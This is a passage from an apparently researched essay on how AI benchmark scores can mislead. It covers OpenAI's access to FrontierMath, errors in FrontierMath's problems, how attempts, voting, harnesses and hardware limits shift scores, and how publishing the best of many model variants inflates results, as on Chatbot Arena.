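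OpenAI's answer went further than the promise. The forum user bruce quotes Nat, an OpenAI employee, as saying that the company did not use FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". According to Nat, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had finalized the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. This is plausible because FrontierMath was new when OpenAI announced o3. The statement doesn't cover later models, which OpenAI developed when it already had the problems.

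As a safeguard, Epoch planned a *held-out set* of 50 problems for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu's first reply gave the impression that this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, although The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test.

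### The announced o3 score and the released model

OpenAI said in December 2024 that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%. BusinessGhana quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as attributing the result to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computation on each problem. OpenAI's published results also included a much lower figure for o3. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, which matched the lower figure.

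At least four things had changed between the two tests.

| Difference | What is established | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The released o3 was a different model | How much this lowered the score |
| Computation | OpenAI used aggressive settings and gave the released model less | How much OpenAI used per problem |
| Harness | Epoch did not use OpenAI's method | Whether OpenAI's harness was stronger |
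| Problem set | OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch 290 | Whether the added problems were harder |

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of o3 in December. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different and had less computation available. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou explained that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use, according to Dataconomy (2025).

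ARC Prize's own results show how large such a change can be. On the same set of puzzles, the preview scored 76% with less computation and 88% with more. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, and at high effort it returned too few answers for a reliable score. Differences in training may also explain some of the drop, because OpenAI had included 75% of the benchmark's dataset in the preview's training and said it did not train the released model directly on that data.

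Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the harness and the problem set as possible explanations for the gap. The change of problems could account for most of it only through an extreme coincidence. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If Epoch's larger set included all 180, a model that still solved those 45 and failed every added problem would score 15.5%. Epoch had also removed ten problems to publish as samples. If o3 had solved all ten, the figure would fall to 12%, still slightly above what Epoch measured.

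A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt at high effort with a Python tool, and called the figure provisional. Epoch got 11%, which is below the floor of about 17% that the same arithmetic gives, so something else must have differed here too. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports the explanation of Glazer, who had read the records of OpenAI's run, that the model had drastically longer to reason than users could give it.

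OpenAI's 25% therefore looks like an accurate score for a model and an amount of computation that customers couldn't buy. Chen mentioned the computation when he announced the score, but neither he nor OpenAI gave enough detail for anyone to work out how well the released product would do.

### Results on the held-out problems

The o3 gap is weak evidence of whether OpenAI gained from seeing the questions, because too many other things changed. The held-out problems allow a more direct test. If access helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has than on the held-out ones.

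By 2026 FrontierMath had two parts, Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports which problems OpenAI had before Epoch revised the benchmark in June 2026. OpenAI had all 290 unpublished questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, while Epoch withheld both for the other 20. Epoch called all of these problems "private", meaning that the public could not see them, although OpenAI had most of the questions.

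| Model and part of the benchmark | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (either of two runs) | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

The GPT-5 Pro row is based on the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI concluded that the GPT-5.2 Pro result showed no evidence of over-fitting, which means tuning a model so closely to particular questions that the gains don't carry over to others. All three Tier 4 results are evidence against an unfair advantage.

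The result for Tiers 1–3 is in the opposite direction. Epoch correctly says that the difference is not statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The data are consistent with both no advantage and a 20-point advantage.

The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard, but the Tier 4 results suggest that the held-out ones may be easier. Testing other companies' models could settle this, since their developers have seen neither group. If Google's and Anthropic's models also do much better on the held-out Tier 4 problems, those problems are easier, and any advantage OpenAI gained from seeing the other problems would make the gap smaller for its own models.

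Even a perfect comparison of this kind would miss tuning towards FrontierMath's style, because that would raise scores on both groups similarly. Such tuning wouldn't necessarily teach a model bad mathematics, but the format does reward shortcuts. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, judged GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions valid but noted that both relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

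Branford and Kraft write that the agreement between OpenAI and Epoch "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The secrecy deserves much of that criticism, because it denied mathematicians a choice about their own work and kept readers from taking a conflict of interest into account. But there is no clear evidence that OpenAI's access raised the scores, so the criticism is too strong as a judgement on them.

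### Errors in 42% of the problems

Errors in FrontierMath's problems were a larger fault, unrelated to OpenAI's access. Epoch AI had once estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. An audit later found errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark on June 12, 2026. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

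Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the rankings stayed much the same. The errors therefore distorted estimates of how much mathematics a model could do more than they distorted comparisons between models. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57% on the old version, on which GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%. The actual maximum score depends on how many of the errors affected the marking, but a model that scored 50% may have been able to do far more than half of the mathematics being tested.

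When the new version came out, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Any advantage OpenAI got from its access was not enough to keep Anthropic, which had no such access, from taking first place.

Few outsiders could have found the errors, because Epoch had published only 12 problems. But even published problems may not get checked closely. The first sample problem had been public for four months when *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that it made no sense as stated, which had taken five minutes to notice. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that a formula was wrong, but thought that models had basically understood what the problem meant.

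### Secrecy and outside checks

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it argued for private tests because public tests, and even their solutions, can end up in training data. Test developers can reduce this risk by password-protecting test files and adding canary strings, unusual bits of text that let a company find and remove the files before training. OpenAI preferred privately written tasks graded by trained reviewers. It admitted that this approach takes a lot of resources but considered it increasingly necessary.

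That is a good argument for keeping questions out of training data, but it doesn't show that a company being scored should hold them. If OpenAI commissions the tasks and scores its own models on them, the only party that can see the tasks is also the one with the most to gain from a high score.

Secret questions also make a score harder to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives an example from a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini seemed to show that the model was strong at mathematics, but it did worse on school competition problems that require proofs than the writer had in ninth grade. Without seeing the FrontierMath questions, the writer could not tell whether a future score of 60% would mean better reasoning or just more problems that turned out to need few ideas.

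Google DeepMind's internal capability index is even less open, because outsiders can't recompute the score at all. In October 2026 the company used the index to support its claim that AI was not yet significantly speeding up its own development. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

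Whether an index rises steadily can depend on how its tests are weighted. Suppose an index combines two tests. Models gain 10 points on test A in each of two years, while on test B they gain 5 points in the first year and 15 in the second. With equal weights, the index rises by 7.5 points and then 12.5, so progress seems to be accelerating. With 90% of the weight on test A, it rises by 9.5 and then 10.5, which looks almost steady. There is no evidence that DeepMind chose its weights to get a particular result. But readers can't try other weights, so they can trust the trend only as much as they trust the company.

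The IBIB paper of September 2026 was more open about its conflict of interest, disclosing that its writers work for a vendor and rank rival systems. Readers can therefore look harder at the choices that might favour the vendor, which FrontierMath's readers couldn't do in November 2024. Disclosure doesn't correct a biased choice of tasks, though, and readers who can't inspect the tasks can do little except trust the ranking less.

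### Partial remedies

Giving the questions to a third party can keep them both secret and independent of the companies being tested. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends held-out test sets under strict access controls, with long-term funding for organisations outside the leading AI companies. It also suggests tests that add new questions every month.

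The third party still has to show the questions to the model, which usually runs on its developer's computers. For data security, Epoch tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company's servers. It had no such option with GPT-5.2 Pro and entered the problems by hand on OpenAI's ChatGPT website. The held-out questions therefore passed through OpenAI's systems, though the solutions did not. A held-out set protects the answers better than the questions, and a company that got hold of the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

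The held-out set also needs to be large. Epoch would have needed to hold out about 160 problems instead of 53 to make a ten-point gap like the one in Tiers 1–3 statistically clear. Larger sets cost more, and one forum user roughly estimated that the original FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

A company can pay for testing without the terms OpenAI originally had. When xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish the results whatever they were. Under this arrangement, the tester still depends on its customers for income, but the sponsor does not control disclosure.

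Sample questions show outsiders a benchmark's format and give some idea of its difficulty, but they are a poor way to estimate what share of its questions are faulty. If a fifth were faulty, a random sample of 12 would still contain no faulty ones about 7% of the time. Samples are often not random either, and a company that picks its own can pick the best questions.

Publishing all the questions once a test has served its purpose would let outsiders find the errors, rescore old results and see what kinds of problem the models had solved. Publication would come too late for anyone who had already bought a product because of its score. For FrontierMath, it would also need OpenAI's consent, although there is little reason left to keep the problems secret now that the best model scores close to 90%.

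Some unsolved mathematics problems offer a way around the trade-off. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Anyone can read them, there was no known solution to leak, and the proof-checking language Lean can verify a proof without a human marker. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a similar collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. But a published solution can enter the training data of later models, so each problem is useful only until somebody solves it. Such tests also give little information about models that can't yet solve any of the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro, which had just set a record on the ordinary FrontierMath, solved none of the problems in the second collection.

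## How test conditions change the score

OpenAI's and Epoch AI's tests of o3 on FrontierMath differed in several conditions, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each one affected the score. Other researchers have kept the model fixed and changed one condition at a time. Some conditions shift a score by a point or two and others by ten or more, and a few affect the cost of a test much more than the score.

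### Several attempts at each task

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A tester can let the model try several times and report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary score for a single attempt.

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

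pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves the task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts.

A model's average pass@1 on a benchmark isn't enough to work out its average pass@k, or the reverse. On a benchmark of two tasks, one model might solve each task 30% of the time, while another solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Both average 30% on a single attempt. With five attempts at each task, the first model scores 83% and the second only 49%, because extra attempts don't help the second model on the task it never solves.

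A tester can give a model credit for one correct answer in five attempts because the tester has the answer key. Some users have a substitute for the key. A programmer with thorough tests can ask for five versions of a function and keep one that passes, and a mathematician can do the same with a proof checker. But someone who asks five times whether a rash is dangerous has no way to tell which answer is right, and choosing one at random brings the success rate back to 30%.

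### Voting

With majority voting, the model answers the same question several times and the tester takes the most common answer, without needing an answer key. If a model gets a yes/no question right 60% of the time, a vote among five answers is right 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 32%, because it reinforces whatever the model already tends to answer. On a test with one question that the model gets right 90% of the time and another that it gets right 40% of the time, voting raises the first to 99% and lowers the second to 32%, so the average stays at about 65%.

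Voting helps more when there are many possible wrong answers. Every answer on AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. If a model finds the right number 40% of the time and otherwise makes a different mistake each time, the right number will nearly always win a vote among 64 of its answers.

A user can get the same benefit by asking the question 64 times and taking the most common answer, at roughly 64 times the cost. This works for numbers and multiple-choice answers, but 64 essays or programs will rarely have a most common version.

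### Gemini Ultra on MMLU

In December 2023, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced that Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and called it the first model to outperform human experts, whose score MMLU's creators had put at 89.8%. On its product page, Google set the 90.0% beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure was labelled "5-shot", meaning the model saw five sample questions with answers before each real one. Google added in a note that earlier models had been tested with different prompting techniques.

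Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), explains how the company got 90.0%. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times for each question. Google counted the majority answer if enough of the answers agreed, and otherwise counted the model's single most likely answer, given without written reasoning. Its researchers chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using questions set aside for that purpose. They tested GPT-4 with the same procedure and also published results from simpler procedures.

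| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Most likely answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| Majority of 32 answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% | about −2.3 |
| Majority of 32, or most likely answer if they disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |

Gemini Ultra led under only one of the four procedures, the one Google's own researchers had devised. Its lead under that procedure was 2.7 points, compared with 3.6 on the product page. The claim that it outperformed human experts depended on the same procedure, since it scored about five or six points below them under the other three.

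Whenever Gemini Ultra's 32 answers to a question disagreed too much, the new approach fell back on an answer given without any reasoning. That fits poorly with Pichai and Hassabis's statement that the approach let Gemini think more carefully before answering difficult questions. Voting alone added only one point to Gemini Ultra's score, and the fallback added another five. Google's researchers thought written reasoning could make answers worse when a model was inconsistent, which would explain why the fallback helped.

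Customers had no setting to turn this procedure on, though Zvi wished for one in *Gemini 1.0*. A programmer could have built the procedure, but choosing the level of agreement requires similar questions with known answers.

Google did not always feature its highest score. On MMMU, a test with images, taking the most common of several answers to each question raised Gemini Ultra's score from 59.4% to 62.4%, but Google listed the lower score on its product page.

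### Grok 3 on AIME

xAI's announcement of its Grok 3 model, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported 93.3% on the 2025 AIME questions "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Cons@64 stands for "consensus at 64", a vote among 64 answers. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures behind the comparison between Grok 3 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

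| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini at high effort | 86.6% | not shown |

Grok 3 appeared to lead o3-mini by 6.7 points when only the Grok models' scores used voting, but it trailed by 9.3 points when both models were scored on a single attempt. Voting also changed the order of xAI's own models. Grok 3 mini scored higher than Grok 3 on a single attempt, but Grok 3 gained almost twice as much from voting and overtook it.

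An OpenAI employee objected publicly, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that xAI was only copying OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had published scores with voting, but Data Phoenix points out that it had given that advantage to its older model, which made the new model's win harder. OpenAI scored o1 with 64 votes and showed that o3-mini beat it on a single attempt.

xAI had disclosed the method in its text and through its single-attempt scores, but readers needed to know what "cons@64" meant. Its charts showed the extra gain as a shaded region. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, written the day after the launch by someone who follows the field professionally, asked what the shaded regions showed and noted that nobody could tell what each result had cost to produce. The article still ranked Grok 3 among the best models available.

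### Reasoning effort

Many models now let the user choose the reasoning effort. Higher settings usually raise scores on hard problems, but with diminishing returns. According to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), the preview of o3 needed 172 times as much computation to gain about 12 points on ARC Prize's puzzles. Each doubling of the computation added about 1.6 points on average. Most of the extra computation was spent on repeated attempts, since the model produced 1,024 samples for each puzzle instead of 6. A figure for "computation" can include both longer thinking and more attempts.

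Some companies sell access to the higher-scoring setup. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them, Scientific American reported. A version called Heavy, which runs several copies of the model together on a problem, scored 44.4%. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025) lists the price of Heavy as $300 a month. Customers who paid that could use the system that got the top score, unlike with o3 on FrontierMath, but customers with an ordinary subscription could not expect the same results.

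At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI was clearer than most companies about its test conditions. In a note under the results in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), it stated that it had tested every model at high effort, and that this was the upper bound of what a user might experience. In ChatGPT, software called a router sent each question to either a fast model or one that reasons at length, and a smaller model took over after a user reached a usage limit. The note was accurate, but OpenAI didn't publish scores for the mixture of models that most people would use.

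By the second half of 2026, companies had begun to put the effort level in the model's name. *The table was honest*, by Onyx Digital Intelligence, describes the launch table for Grok 4.6, in which xAI labelled its entries "Grok 4.6 High" and "Grok 4.5 High". One company's "high" setting may allow far more computation than another's. According to the table's footnote, rivals' scores were the best that the rivals or other public sources had reported, but the footnote did not give the number of attempts behind any score. Using the best available scores is generous to the rivals, who had the top result on seven of the ten benchmarks. It also means that the scores in one row may come from different harnesses and numbers of attempts.

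### The harness and its tools

*SWE-agent* (2024) was an early measurement of how much a harness affects a model's score. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the 300 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, using either an ordinary command line or their own harness, also called SWE-agent, which had special commands for searching, viewing and editing code. They tested each harness with and without a worked example, and compared both harnesses with a simpler method.

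| What GPT-4 Turbo had to work with | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Files picked by a search program, one chance to write the fix | 2.7% |
| Command line | 7.3% |
| Command line and worked example | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | 16.3% |
| SWE-agent and worked example | 18.0% |

The SWE-agent harness with the example scored 10.7 points higher than the bare command line without it, but only part of that gap came from the harness. The harness added 7.0 points when both versions had the example and 9.0 when neither did.

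Much of the improvement came from better editing tools. On a plain command line, GPT-4 Turbo had to rewrite whole files or use a tool that works best on single lines. SWE-agent let it replace a range of lines, showed it the result, and rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error. The score fell to 10.3% without the editing command and to 15.0% without the error check. The check mattered because the model often failed to recover from a bad edit. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2% once the first try had failed.

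Adding tools did not always raise the score. The model solved 12.0% of the tasks with one search tool, fewer than the 15.7% it solved with no search tool. The tool displayed its results one at a time, and the model often paged through all of them until it ran out of budget.

The choice of harness also affected which model scored higher. On the full SWE-bench, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 3.8% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.3% when each model had one chance to write a fix. With the SWE-agent harness, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.5% and Claude 3 Opus scored 10.5%.

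Researchers disagree about how much the choice of harness still matters for newer models. *Position* (2026) reports differences of 20 points or more between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Zhang and colleagues cite gaps on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. However, Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model, and only the largest was clearly more than chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for models run on all 642 of its tasks in three harnesses. Two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored almost the same in each harness, and only one of the six pairs of results for them showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points.

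Chance explains part of the disagreement. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of agents on SWE-bench Verified tasks. With nothing changed, a model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. If someone tests a model once in each of five equally good harnesses, and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the best and worst scores will be about 3.5 points apart on average. A five-point spread is therefore weak evidence that the harness matters, though chance can't account for a spread of 20 points.

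*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared how much scores changed when the harness was changed with how much they changed when the same harness was run again. No harness was consistently best across seven models, but some pairings stood out. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one harness beat a minimal alternative called mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on a set of hard tasks. A harness that helped one model could hurt another, so a company can't correct for the harness by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

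The largest effect may be on cost. AI companies charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word. Vats and Golev found that the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times between harnesses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, with nearly the same accuracy. A customer could halve the bill by choosing the first harness, but the scores alone wouldn't show that.

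Older models probably needed more help from a harness. GPT-4 Turbo struggled to edit files from a command line, while the best models of 2026 carry out long tasks that way. This would explain why some recent score differences between harnesses are small, but not why others are 10 or 20 points. I know of no study that has tested this explanation directly.

Users may not get a model's higher score if their product runs it in a different harness. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.8% in Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, and 80.5% in Terminus 2, the benchmark makers' own harness. Claude Code users have the harness used for the first score, but a company that connects the model to its own software has neither harness and may do better or worse. The leaderboard gives each score a margin of 2.3 points either way, so the difference between them may be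 mostly chance.

### Time and hardware limits

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on agents that write software, its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of the tasks failed because of faults in the computer system, mostly unrelated to the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to memory and processor limits. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a strict maximum and shut the task down as soon as the agent exceeded it, even briefly, while the official leaderboard's system enforced the limits less strictly.

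Anthropic then ran the same model in the same harness under six resource limits, from the strictest to none. Across that range, the score rose by 6 points, or about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of system faults fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, system faults fell by only 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 because the agent could solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

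One task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of standard software packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a tight memory limit, the system shuts them down during installation, before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed either way. Both approaches are reasonable, but the memory limit affects which model scores higher.

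The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of those tasks ten times each, and increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points.

Limits on time and spending can also affect scores, though often less than one might expect. *SWE-agent* stopped work on a task once it had cost $4. Of the tasks the model solved, it finished 93% before reaching that limit, compared with 69% of all tasks, so the researchers doubted that a larger budget would help much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* similarly found that a typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as a successful one. But a budget can also be too small for any valid solution to finish, which was one of the faults that led to corrections in 28 tasks for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

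When a test has a time limit, the speed of the company's servers also affects the score. Anthropic's staff had the impression that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they hadn't measured this. A company can set aside machines for testing its own model, but an outside tester usually can't and may get a lower score for that reason alone.

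Anthropic recommends treating a lead of under 3 points with suspicion unless the testers have documented and matched their hardware settings. The advice is more credible because it also applies to Anthropic's own narrow leads. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench resets the time, processor and memory limits using Anthropic's method, and has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous version.

### Tasks left out

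OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of SWE-bench Verified, based on a fixed set of 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that OpenAI had checked on its own systems. Leaving out a few tasks was common. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic ran 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. A task is typically left out because its tests need an internet connection or depend on software that is the wrong version.

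A reader can work out how much the missing tasks could matter. If a model scores s on m of a benchmark's n tasks, its score on all n tasks must lie between

s × m / n and (s × m + n − m) / n.

GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which means it solved about 357. If it had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would be 71.5%. If it had solved them all, its score would be 76.1%. A rival that solved 74% of the full set might therefore be ahead of GPT-5 or behind it.

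The true figure is probably close to the reported one. A task that fails because it needs the internet isn't necessarily harder or easier than the others, and if GPT-5 solved the missing tasks at its usual rate, its score would stay at 74.9%. OpenAI also used a fixed list, so it wasn't dropping tasks after each model had failed them. The range matters mainly when two models are within a few points of each other, as leading models often are. If OpenAI had run 489 tasks instead of 477, the range would be about half as wide.

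### What a model can do and what a buyer gets

Companies have a good reason to test their models under conditions that let them perform at their best. When OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to check for dangerous autonomy, a test with low effort, one attempt and little memory could have made a dangerous model look safe. Someone trying to break into a computer can make many attempts and will know when one has worked. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. This makes pass@100 a better guide to the risk than pass@1.

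A business usually needs an agent to get every job right. If the agent does five jobs a day and gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all five right on only 59% of days. The business needs to know how the product performs on the first attempt, at the default setting and at a price it is willing to pay, which even an accurate score at maximum effort doesn't show.

Maximum performance is also hard to establish. A tester can nearly always add more attempts, more computation or a better harness, so a "maximum" score is only what one team achieved with the resources it used. Vats and Golev suggest choosing a model and harness by their success rate within a fixed limit on tokens or time, and reporting the cost next to the score. A safety researcher could then look at the results of the most expensive runs, and a buyer at the results of runs they could afford.

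Even if a company has good reason to test its model at maximum effort, it should compare scores obtained under the same conditions. To show Gemini Ultra at its best, Google should have compared it with the 87.3% for GPT-4 in Google's own technical report. xAI had no voting score for o3-mini, so it should have compared single attempts, on which Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini.

A maximum score should not be presented as a typical one. In its GPT-5 announcement, OpenAI listed the model's record scores in mathematics, coding and health and added that "those gains show up in everyday use". The mathematics and coding scores came from a high-effort setting, which OpenAI described in a note as the upper bound of what a user might experience. OpenAI did have some evidence about everyday use. With web search switched on, GPT-5's answers to questions typical of ChatGPT's traffic were about 45% less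 likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's.

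## Publishing the best of many results

A company can raise its published scores without changing the tasks or test conditions, by taking many measurements and publishing only the best. It can test many versions of a model and report only the one that scored highest, or run one model on many benchmarks and report only those where it did well.

### How much selection adds

Before a release, a company usually has several *model variants*, which differ in training or settings. A variant's measured score is its true score plus some random error. Suppose a company has ten equally good variants, tests each once and publishes the highest score. That score will usually come from a variant whose error happened to be large and positive.

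If the errors follow a bell curve, a single score has about a 7% chance of coming out at least 1.5 standard deviations too high. With ten variants, the chance that at least one does so is 50%. On average, the highest of N scores exceeds the true score by

m(N) × s,

where s is the standard deviation of the error and m(N) depends only on the number of variants.

| Variants tested | m(N) | Average excess if s is 5 points | Average excess if s is 10 points |
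|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 | 22.5 |

The first few variants matter most. Ten variants already give about three quarters of the gain from 27.

In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter compares this practice to running an experiment with 1,000 different random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random choices) and reporting only the best result. A company can do much the same with a single model by running a test several times and reporting the best score. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred everyday tasks on the leading models once a day for two weeks in August 2026. Scores varied enough from day to day that the top three models often swapped places. A company that tested its model on each of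 those days could have announced its best day's score.

In practice, variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of t, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), and the top-scoring variant appears m(N) × √(t² + s²) points better than the average variant. On average, a share t² / (t² + s²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck. With ten variants and both t and s equal to 10 points, the winner appears 22 points better than average but is really 11 points better. If t is 20 and s is 5, it appears 32 points better, and 30 of those points are real.

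Retesting the winning variant on fresh tasks removes the luck that raised its first score and leaves the real difference. If the company publishes the second score and sells that variant, it has misled nobody about how the product performs on the test. The score doesn't show whether the variant is also better at anything else.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as an academic project. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, in which a model of strength a beats a model of strength b with probability a / (a + b). It then converts the strengths to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

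Chatbot Arena is a third-party benchmark whose visitors write the questions and judge the answers. But AI companies could test unreleased model variants there under code names, see the scores privately, and decide what to release.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To count the private variants, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their makers. Singh and colleagues found no private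 variants from university laboratories.

The researchers could not see the variants' scores, so they simulated the effect of choosing the best. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because adding variants never lowers the expected maximum. The gain also depends on how much the simulated variants' scores differ. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from ten variants needs a standard deviation of about 65 points, while 50 points from 20 variants needs about 27.

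The researchers also ran an experiment on the real site in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site's operators that they were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance alone would produce a gap of that size more than a quarter of the time. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so part of it was probably real. A developer who picked the better of just two variants could therefore gain several places, either by luck or by finding a version that voters preferred.

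Singh and several of her co-authors work for Cohere, which made the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of their models to voters less often than rival models. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the 100-point figure, which depends on an assumption the researchers chose. It doesn't affect the arithmetic of selection or the scores of the identical copies.

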